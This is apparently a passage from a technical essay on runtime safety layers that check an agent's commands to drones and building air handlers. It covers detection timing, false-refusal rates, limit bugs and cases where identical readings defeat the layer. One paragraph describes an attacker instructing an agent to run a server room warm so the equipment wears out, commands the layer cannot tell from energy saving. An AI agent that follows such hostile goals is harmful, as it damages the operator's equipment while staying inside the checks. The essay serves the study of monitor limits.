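A collision monitor detects no impossible missions because it has no information about them. The monitor in the third row detected many of the faults but did not improve the completion rate, because it usually detected them too late. The completion rate also depended on how far ahead the prediction went. Predicting one step ahead gave 52%, two steps gave 54% and four steps gave 72%, while longer predictions added almost nothing.

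Looking ahead can also make the monitor refuse good commands. In runs without faults, it refused 1% of them with a one-step prediction, 8% with four steps and 11% with six, but only 2% with eight. The lack of a steady pattern suggests that there were too few of these runs to choose a setting from them. In all 30 failed missions analysed, the fallback had started but could not rescue the mission, so better detection alone would probably not have saved them.

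The air handler could fail in the same way. Suppose the room has to be at 23 °C by 09:00 and can cool by at most 1 °C an hour. At 07:00 it is at 26 °C, which is below the 27.0 °C limit, so the layer would accept another rise. But the room already needs three hours to cool and has only two. To catch this, the layer needs the deadline and the cooling rate, so that it can stop accepting rises while the room can still cool in time.

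### What a correct layer cannot catch

A layer can pass every test against the manual and still enforce a wrongly chosen limit. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a study in which Wang's team sorted 569 bugs in drone autopilots into eight categories. One category is "limit bugs", in which the software has an incorrect limit for a parameter, such as one that permits negative values.

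The layer also can't detect the intent behind a permitted command. An agent might keep a server room at 26.5 °C to save energy, or because an attacker has instructed it to shorten the life of the equipment. The commands are identical in both cases, so a layer that checks only the commands and the plant must treat them the same way. Signed instructions can limit who may set the agent's goals, but they don't help if the signer has bad intentions.

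Finally, a fault can produce the same readings as a healthy plant. Suppose one room is at 25.5 °C with an accurate sensor, and another is at 27.5 °C with a sensor that reads 2 °C low. If the layer's other inputs are also the same, it must treat both rooms alike, so it will either wrongly accept a rise in the warmer room or wrongly refuse one in the cooler room.

Adding chance to the decision does not help. If the layer accepts the rise with probability `p`, then

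```
P(false acceptance in the warmer room) = p
P(false rejection in the cooler room)  = 1 − p
```

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so no program can make both small. The engineers can only choose which mistake to make less likely, unless they give the layer another measurement that differs between the two rooms.
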